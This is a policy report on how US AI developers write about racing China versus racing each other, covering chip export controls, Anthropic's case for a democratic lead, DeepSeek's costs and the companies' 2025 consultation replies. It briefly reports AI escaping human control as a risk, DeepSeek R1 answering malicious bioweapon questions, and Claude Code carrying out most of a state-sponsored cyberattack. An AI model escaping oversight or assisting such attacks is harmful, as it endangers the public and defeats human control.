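# How American AI developers write about racing China and about racing each other

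## Two rivalries and the texts that describe them

American companies that build advanced AI compete with one another for customers, researchers, money and the best model. They also work within a larger contest between the United States and China, and when their executives write for the public or the government, they often name China as the competitor. People who follow the industry disagree about whether this is a fair description of its situation, a convenient one, or both.

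This report covers the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI. Company rivalry means the competition among these firms, which has been about speed from early on. Researchers who were alarmed at OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical article from Transformer, an outlet that covers AI policy. The competition is also very expensive. The International Energy Agency put the capital spending of five large technology companies above $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise another 75% in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

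The China-race framing describes AI competition mainly as a contest between the United States (or democracies in general) and China. Competition with China and competition among American developers can both produce race dynamics, in which each competitor's speed pushes the others to go faster or take less care. A laboratory that skips a month of testing loses the same month whether it is racing an American rival or China. The remedies differ, though, because American law applies to the American rival.

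Writers also disagree about what the race is for. Many see it as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, OpenAI's chief executive concedes that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and uses it for systems that handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields (Altman, 2025). Some people expect whoever builds AGI first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good, so being a few months ahead could decide the outcome. Several officials in the Trump administration instead define winning as diffusion, the spread of American AI through economies and across countries, which makes a few months matter much less.

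### Who writes what, and for whom

The texts come in several kinds, and it matters who reads them. Testimony goes to legislators, who have often settled on the framing beforehand. Altman testified in May 2025 at a Senate hearing entitled "Winning the AI Race". In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opens a hearing on 3 December 2026 by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". A witness who talks about China at such a hearing is responding to the committee's framing, so testimony is rather weak evidence of which competitor worries an executive most.

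Responses to government consultations have a narrower readership, the officials drafting a policy. Companies use them to make requests. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan is the usual example, and it mentions China more than 30 times by Transformer's count. Company policy papers make similar requests at greater length, for legislative staff, think tanks and journalists.

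Chief executives' essays reach a much more varied audience of employees, possible recruits, investors and officials. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has used his to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. Former employees write essays too. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", which called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

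The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that began "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Later that year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race with China aimed at ordinary voters.

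Critics of the race framing often mention Scale AI, Palantir (defence software), Nvidia (chips) and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, none of which is a frontier developer. Their business interests differ from those of OpenAI or Anthropic, and from each other's. Much of the evidence against "Silicon Valley" is about these four companies.

### The chip export controls

The contest between states has entered the law through rules on compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US export controls that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In October 2022 BIS set out to limit China's ability to buy high-end chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most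 expansive export-control action in decades.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) details how Nvidia then redesigned its chips to fit the controls and BIS tightened them. Nvidia made versions for China that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used one of them for a language model. In 2023 BIS closed the gap by setting limits on a chip's total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in 2024, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration rescinded that rule. It also required a licence for the H20, then in August 2025 approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.

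The United States has since both loosened and tightened its export rules. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News. A BIS rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must show that the processing power they send to China is no more than half of what they ship to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS also requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment.

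The tightening of export controls has focused on chips outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarises guidance from May 2026, which confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. On 16 November BIS issued a further rule, which it said was meant to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted computing power in third countries (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences too.

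As of early December 2026, Chinese companies may buy H200s if Washington grants a licence, but they may not buy the newer Blackwell chips. In practice the trade has stalled. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping, without explaining why. Beijing had meanwhile restricted imports to depend less on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Congress may go further. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, which is not yet law, would bar Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months.

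### How the framing took hold, 2017 to 2023

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *Transformer* traces American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. Within the year, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS had paid for an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the technological contest to the space race.

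Altman reportedly went further in private. In 2017 he told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. The account became public only in April 2026, in a *New Yorker* article that Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. Somatirtha writes in *Sam Altman’s AI Race Claim Sparks US Funding Controversy* that officials pressed Altman for proof and got nothing concrete. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and that one official considered the claim a "sales pitch". All of this comes from one magazine's interviews about meetings nine years earlier, but if it is right, an American developer was describing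 a Chinese race to AGI before US officials could find evidence of one.

The following year, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook (now Meta), cited competition from China to argue against regulation rather than to make a case about AGI. He was testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat" and that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind them. Although Zuckerberg wanted fewer rules and Altman had wanted money, both argued that America could not accept limits that a rival abroad did not face.

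Academic criticism came almost as early. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of a race narrative from the risks of an actual race, and worried that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, and their two examples cover both rivalries: industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and states such as China were announcing ambitions for global leadership.

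The National Security Commission on AI gave the framing official standing in 2021. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and industry figures held many of its seats. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The first three measures would help American technology firms, though the equipment controls would reduce some firms' sales.

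Commission alumni carried these ideas into government. Jason Matheny, for example, moved from the commission to a White House technology post, and Transformer, relying on reporting by *WIRED*, says he was among the people behind the October 2022 controls. Concern about AGI was already part of the motive for restricting China's access to chips when those controls came out, weeks before ChatGPT. That concern grew among senior Biden officials after ChatGPT's release, when people in policy circles began talking about AGI arriving soon and suddenly, and giving lasting dominance to whoever had it first.

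This history warrants some caution because much of it comes from an article in Transformer. The article grew out of an academic paper that its writer is preparing with ÓhÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently support the 2018 warning. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the think tanks in the story and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The writer discloses both the joint paper and the funding.

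### Three separate claims

Critics of the China-race framing tend to make three claims together. The first is that developers describe the contest mainly as one between states. The second is that talk of the China race replaces analysis of company rivalry. The third is that the framing brings the companies money, lighter regulation or protection from competitors. Each claim could be true even if the other two were false, so each needs its own evidence.

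Emphasis is the easiest to check because mentions can be counted, but the count depends heavily on which texts are included. We can't infer what a company publishes for other readers from thirty mentions of China in its submission to an administration that wants to beat China. Heavy emphasis on China also doesn't imply that it displaces discussion of competition among developers. Amodei has argued for years that democracies must stay ahead of China, and he also directly addressed competition among developers in essays published in September and November 2026 on pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up.

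Displacement is harder to show, because an analysis can be missing for many reasons. Competition law gives a company's lawyers grounds to discourage executives from writing about their rivals' plans, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. The focus on China may also be sincere. In January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior team came back to China, and those officials were not selling AI models. Even Transformer, which is as critical as anyone, is mostly referring to regulation and cooperation with Beijing when it describes what gets crowded out, and it hardly mentions rivalry among the American developers.

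A company can profit from the framing without making it a main theme. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A single well-timed warning like that may help a company more than a book of essays. But the fact that a company profits from a claim is weak evidence about whether the claim is true. In EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market, while Amodei holds that the United States should not sell China powerful chips at all. The two positions cannot both be good policy, yet each suits the man who holds it, since Huang sells chips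 and Amodei's company competes with the models that Chinese developers would train on them.

The framing can also hurt the companies that benefit from it. On 3 December, Scott used it to ask whether American companies, in this case Nvidia, could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

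## The case for a democratic lead secured by export controls

Anthropic has made much the same argument for chip controls since October 2024, in essays by Amodei, Senate testimony and a long policy paper. The argument runs roughly as follows. AI that outperforms people at almost everything is at most a few years away, and building it takes millions of advanced chips. China cannot make enough of them, so the United States and its allies can hold it back by refusing to sell them. Whoever builds such AI first may stay ahead, because the AI will help to build its successors. An authoritarian government with that lead would be among the worst outcomes imaginable, so chip controls matter more than almost anything else Washington decides about AI. Critics dispute every step, and Anthropic's replies depend heavily on the assumption that the decisive years are very near.

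### The "entente" of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good AI could do. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for peace and democracy, since better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when very capable AI arrives. His "current guess" at how to achieve this is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that backed it, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under "Atoms for Peace". As more countries accepted, even the coalition's worst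 adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the contest. Amodei calls the best case an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell, and expects it to be very hard to reach.

Chips were only one item in that plan, but within three months they had become central. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a *Wall Street Journal* article of 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the incoming administration to combine faster development with strong export controls. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The two forecast that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They also wrote that Huawei's best chips were much less capable than Nvidia's, and that there was no noteworthy cluster of Huawei chips outside China.

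Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Withholding chips seemed to have little point if a Chinese company could nearly match American models on a small budget, and Amodei responded to this objection with a calculation.

### What DeepSeek's costs implied

DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 is built on, and many commentators compared that with the billions that American companies spend. Amodei argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 cost about what anyone following the industry should have expected.

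He starts from two trends. The first is that bigger training budgets produce better models. In his illustrative figures, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The second is that engineers keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. In 2020 his team estimated that saving at about 1.68x a year, and in 2025 he guessed it had reached about 4x.

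Amodei compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was trained nine to twelve months before he wrote. On the 4x trend, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. Amodei judges V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He estimates that it was worse than Sonnet by about 2x on the scaling curve, so half of Sonnet's budget would have bought a model of V3's quality. Multiplying 4 by 2, he calculates that V3 would be on trend if it cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Eight times V3's $6 million is $48 million, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. Amodei knows Sonnet's exact cost but does not give it, and he concludes that DeepSeek was on trend "at best and probably not even that".

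Amodei's argument depends heavily on the factor of two, which is his own estimate, and he heads the company whose model is the yardstick. Without that factor, V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than $24 million, and "a few tens of millions" may well mean more than that. DeepSeek would then look somewhat better than the average developer, but nothing like a company that had done for $6 million what costs others billions, which was the claim Amodei most needed to refute.

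The $6 million also covers only one training run. According to press reports, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American developers had only two or three times as many. He therefore thinks DeepSeek did well because it had a fair number of chips and very good engineers, and he denies that scarcity forced it to innovate.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about 4x a year, but developers raise their spending on the best models about 10x a year because smarter models are worth more. Together, those rates imply that a leading training run is equivalent to about forty from the year before. A company with more chips can apply each efficiency improvement to all of them, so cheaper training makes each chip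 more valuable. On this trend, Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

*Why we (don't) need export control* (2025), a post by a community member on the open-source platform Hugging Face, objects that DeepSeek published its methods, so developers around the world can build on them. Chinese developers have also concentrated on getting more performance out of limited compute, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), the company's fullest statement of the case for controls, answers that better algorithms multiply compute but cannot replace it, and that finding them also takes compute because researchers have to run experiments. This argument is persuasive about who will build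 the strongest model, but less so about who can build one good enough for a particular purpose, because better algorithms also lower costs and keep bringing the performance of last year's best models within reach of developers with fewer chips.

### Whether Washington can withhold the chips

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made this argument to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) calls access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He concedes that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure, that it produces far more science and engineering graduates, and that it has more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. He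 argues that compute is the only major input in which China clearly lags, and that American and allied governments can restrict it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that a developer can make up for weak chips by using more of them, so the total that matters is quality multiplied by quantity. On that measure, Anthropic expects Huawei to produce 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which uses assumptions that favour Huawei. It assumes that Huawei made twice as many AI chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate, and that it will make two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's share still halves because Nvidia's output grows faster. Other estimates are similar or lower. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith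 cited a forecast that Huawei would make 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity that year as the United States. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Huawei's newest chips amount to less than 1% of what its American competitors produce.

China cannot make the chips in quantity any time soon, but it doesn't rely on Huawei alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about an eighth of the world total of 20 million. In January 2025 Amodei had written that the question was whether China could get "millions of chips", and by this count it has them. But most of that compute consists of domestic chips and remote access through the cloud, and no single developer controls all of it. It is therefore worth less for training one very large model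 than the total suggests, and Amodei's distinction between having millions of chips and not having them is no longer as clear.

The 2028 paper's figure of about 11 times more compute for America is one study's estimate of the advantage the United States would have if it strengthened its restrictions. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's compute at about 15% and the share of countries other than the United States and China at 10%, which leaves an American advantage of about five to one. It tentatively estimates that controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones did. On those numbers, the difference in spending explains more of the gap than the controls do, although the two are hard to separate when companies can't legally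 buy the chips they want most.

Smuggling can weaken export controls, but Amodei argued that China might smuggle tens of thousands of chips, not millions, because larger trades are harder to hide. A $1 billion trade can stay hidden, he wrote, but a $10 billion one is hard to hide and a $100 billion one harder still. The research group Epoch AI finds that smuggling grew after the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. Anthropic itself cites a federal case over $2.5 billion of servers and a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. It treats these as loopholes to close, and asks for larger enforcement budgets, limits on foreign data centres and tighter rules on chipmaking equipment.

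Licensed sales may matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations lists a Reuters report of 19 November 2026 in which a House committee says Washington cleared almost 900,000 AI chips for sale to Chinese buyers within half a year. Those chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has paused shipments. But approving sales on that scale is not the policy Anthropic has in mind. Chhabra had asked senators to resist sales of H200-class chips, and Trump allowed them later the same month.

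Controls may also lead China to build its own chip industry sooner, as Huang argues for Nvidia. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, adds in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that supply chains may shift beyond the reach of future controls. Anthropic has replied in writing that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still struggles to make advanced ones. Amodei has conceded more in conversation, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that the controls might even stimulate Chinese chipmaking. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he thinks this will be too late to matter because he expects the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest.

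The dispute therefore depends on timing. Ding jokes that people have been telling him AGI is two years away since he entered the field in 2017, and he points out that Amodei's "2026-2027" has become Anthropic's 2028. That shift is smaller than the joke implies, since Anthropic expects transformative AI to "have arrived" by 2028, at most a year or so later than Amodei's forecast. Ding's stronger point is that if AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, an independent Chinese chip industry becomes a much larger drawback of export controls, and a few years of delay becomes a much smaller benefit.

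### How long a lead would last, and what it would be a lead in

Anthropic has grown more confident that a lead would last. In January 2025, Amodei saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. A year later, he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* of a "runaway advantage" for whichever country first gets AI to design its own successors. By May 2026, Anthropic was stating without qualification that an advantage in compute compounds, producing better algorithms and then a durable lead.

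Amodei told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years isn't feasible. He wanted to use the gap as a buffer for safety work. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead, which it couldn't do in a neck-and-neck race. Export controls appeal to him because they preserve the lead by slowing China, so American developers don't have to give up the time they need to be careful. In the long run he expects some kind of international governance of AI, which he would like the United States to negotiate from a position of strength. This plan is more modest than an "eternal 1991" and easier to defend, since the lead only has to last until the negotiations succeed.

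Critics also complain that nobody has said what the lead is in. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay on pacing, Bauschard (2026) observes that one country might have the best model while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He asks which capability counts, how large the advantage must be and how long it must last. Anthropic had partly answered these questions in May, when it divided the competition into intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience (who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval), and ranked intelligence first. American models are now at least several months ahead, by the estimates Anthropic relies on. It wants a lead of 12–24 months, so that China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the equivalent of an American model released in 2028.

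How those months would turn into military power is much less clear. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new capability in "weeks, not years". Ding, whose book covers more than ten general-purpose technologies, replies that such technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Because Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, he also doubts Amodei's claim that China, if it matched the US in AI, would direct more of it to military use.

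The speed probably depends on the field. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Software can change that fast because nobody has to build a factory. Drones, as Bauschard points out, need minerals, components, production lines and trained units. A one-year lead in models might matter little there. Anthropic's case is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, but one of its main examples complicates the argument because the attackers used an American model. Chhabra told senators that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A larger American lead would not have stopped the attackers, though tighter control over who can use the models might have.

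A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard, drawing on a 2025 report from FP Analytics, warns that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression. But when the president of the Council on Foreign Relations asked Amodei what could halt AI progress, he first named an interruption to the chip supply, giving the example of a military conflict over the "small, disputed territory" where the chips are made.

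### Why an authoritarian lead would be so bad

Amodei thinks the need for human helpers has always limited dictators, because soldiers and police have to carry out orders and some will refuse. AI could remove that limit through autonomous weapons, surveillance that reads and interprets everyone's communications, and propaganda tailored to each person over years. He puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of dangers because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He writes that selling China chips is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

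He considers several reasons the danger might be smaller than he fears. Nuclear weapons might still deter an AI-enabled conqueror, but very capable AI might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. Defences might keep pace with drones and cyberattacks, but only if the defender has comparable AI, so relative strength would still matter. Even a stable balance would not satisfy him, because rival powers could each repress their own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with no outside force able to help.

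Export controls can do only so much about that last possibility, because a government doesn't need the best AI in the world to watch and control its population. Amodei himself writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. A 12–24 month lag would delay that outcome without preventing it, so the controls do more to protect other countries from China than to protect Chinese citizens from their government. Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a serious concern, but he sees a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He compares the reasoning to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy.

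Other critics question whether the United States can be trusted with such a lead. A writer for Current Affairs finds Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", given what the American military has recently done. The Hugging Face post similarly argues that an entente of democracies would in practice mean the United States alone, because none of its allies has much power in AI. Amodei has partly conceded the point. He puts democracies second on his list of dangers and AI companies fourth, though he finds it "somewhat awkward" to say this about AI companies. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. These limits are sensible, but they depend on governments observing them, and Amodei admits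 that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the whole strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American national security interests, whatever one's politics. Bauschard raises what may be the hardest problem for Amodei in particular, who warns that highly autonomous AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that such systems will serve whichever state owns them. If they might not, building them first is worth much less. Amodei's best answer is the buffer argument, which makes the lead a means of solving the control problem, but it works only if American developers use the lead to work on safety.

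### Two worlds, or more than two

Amodei concludes from these premises that one of two "starkly different worlds" will follow. If China obtains millions of chips, the world becomes bipolar, and both sides have very capable AI. He doubts that this would stay balanced, because China could put more talent and money into military uses and already has the larger industrial base. If China does not obtain the chips, the world is unipolar, at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He argues that only well-enforced export controls can keep the chips from China, so they are the most important factor in which world comes about.

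Anthropic turned the two worlds into scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes. American models are 12–24 months ahead and pulling away, and they run much of the world economy. The lead gives the United States leverage to seek Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, partly because Chinese developers trained them on American models' outputs. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad, which run on the Huawei and Alibaba data centres common across poorer countries. Anthropic asks for tighter chip and equipment controls, action against unauthorised copying of American models, and government support for exporting American AI.

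Both the Hugging Face post and Ding reply that other futures are possible. The post describes a multipolar world in which developers everywhere build on openly published models. Ding notes that the divide between American and Chinese AI is already less clear, since Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Other outcomes are also possible, such as tight controls failing to open up a large lead, or a large lead bringing little advantage because China adopts AI more quickly. Anthropic does describe its scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, and it rejects the word "race" if that implies a finish line.

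Its case for strict controls could hold even without the two worlds. If each chip China doesn't get only makes a long American lead slightly more likely, strict controls could still be worth having. But the outcome would no longer depend entirely on that one decision, and Washington would have to weigh the controls against their drawbacks, including the damage Ding expects to cooperation with China on safety.

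### Anthropic's commercial interest

Export controls would help Anthropic, which proposes them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek might now be one of the handful of companies able to train frontier models, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that Anthropic's main competitors are the companies that release strong models. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China also remain available to American buyers. The Decoder, a news site, reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarizes Amodei's position as preferring that all-powerful AI be American-owned rather than Chinese-owned.

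The timing counts somewhat against the cynical reading. Amodei proposed withholding chips in October 2024, before DeepSeek became widely known, although he says Anthropic had already been watching the company for more than a year.

Anthropic also gave up some business in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Chhabra told senators that this put national security ahead of "our near-term profit interest", and that no other frontier developer had gone as far. He did not put a figure on the lost sales, so the size of the sacrifice is hard to judge. In the same testimony he asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese-headquartered companies' access to frontier models across the industry. OpenAI and Google would then have to give up the same customers, and Anthropic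 would no longer be at a disadvantage to its American rivals. His request could reflect sincere belief in the policy, a wish to stop losing customers to competitors, or both.

Ding also worries that many of the people best placed to criticise the 2028 paper, including several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy, now work for Anthropic or hope to. That would help explain why the paper drew less debate than he expected, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

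Controls can also apply to Anthropic itself. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the company's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

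## The case for winning by building faster, regulating less and selling abroad

Anthropic would keep America ahead mainly by slowing China down, but many other companies and officials would rather speed America up. They want to build data centres and power stations quickly, replace the growing number of state laws with one light national standard, and sell American technology to as much of the world as possible. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan follows this approach closely. According to Transformer's summary, the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

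### One consultation, three answers

The White House asked for comments in February 2025, before it wrote the plan. Companies, think tanks and news publishers replied by mid-March, according to Just Security. OpenAI's reply mentions China 30-odd times, a count that means little on its own but can be compared with the replies from Google and Anthropic, which answered the same request in the same fortnight.

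Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, opens by describing the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". He lists four advantages China has, two of which come from other countries' laws. He argues that American states can enforce their AI laws against American companies more easily than against Chinese ones. He also argues that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work regardless of the law, so strict copyright rules hold back only the developers who obey them. He writes that "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies lose fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

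Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) makes many of the same requests but barely mentions China. Google names the country only in a passage on patents, where it worries that foreign owners could use wrongly granted American patents to obstruct American companies. Elsewhere it refers to "a global AI competition" without naming the other competitors.

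Anthropic (2025) treats China mostly as a security threat. The company tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic wants the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | In every group of requests | One passage, on patents | Security threat and target of chip controls |
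| Data centres and power | Faster permits, tax credits, government guarantees | Faster permits, a better grid | Faster permits, 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027 |
| Copyright | Protect training as fair use | Protect training as fair use | No request |
| State laws | Override them for companies in a voluntary federal scheme | Override them for frontier models | No request |
| Government purchasing | Faster security approval, custom models for national security | Several vendors, compatible systems | AI help wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video |
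| Chip controls | Strict for China, looser for friendly countries | "Balanced", with less burden on cloud companies | Tighter, including on the H20 |
| American competitors | Unnamed "hyperscalers" and "legacy IT providers" | Unnamed "legacy vendors" | None named |

The companies' requests overlap much more than their rhetoric does. Google, like OpenAI, wanted to override state laws and protect fair use, but it argued that fifty sets of rules would be confusing and that negotiating with rights holders would be slow. OpenAI could have made the same arguments. It probably cited competition with China because it thought that would persuade this administration, but we can't tell from this whether OpenAI also believed the argument.

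Anthropic said nothing about copyright or state laws, even though it trains on copyrighted text and has to obey state laws too. It could have left them out for many reasons. It was the only one of the three open to compulsory testing. Anthropic wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. Lehane wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership, and Google wanted voluntary evaluations.

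On chips, each company's position fits its business fairly well. Google sells cloud computing abroad, and it complained that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies. OpenAI wanted more countries as customers. It would have kept the rule's three tiers but moved many countries into the top one and removed the limits on how much compute they could buy. China would have stayed in the bottom tier, under wider controls than before. Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule. Buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic thought smugglers might use that allowance.

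None of the three names an American rival, but Google and Lehane both allude to rivals. Google wants officials to fight "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" and to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors", a description that probably includes Microsoft. Lehane wants agencies to buy from frontier developers as well as from their existing suppliers. He also argues for public help with financing, partly on the grounds that newcomers struggle to compete with hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. These complaints are about market share, and none of the three asks whether competing with one another makes developers less careful. Anthropic comes closest when it hopes that companies will agree on a common standard for disclosing how they develop and test their models.

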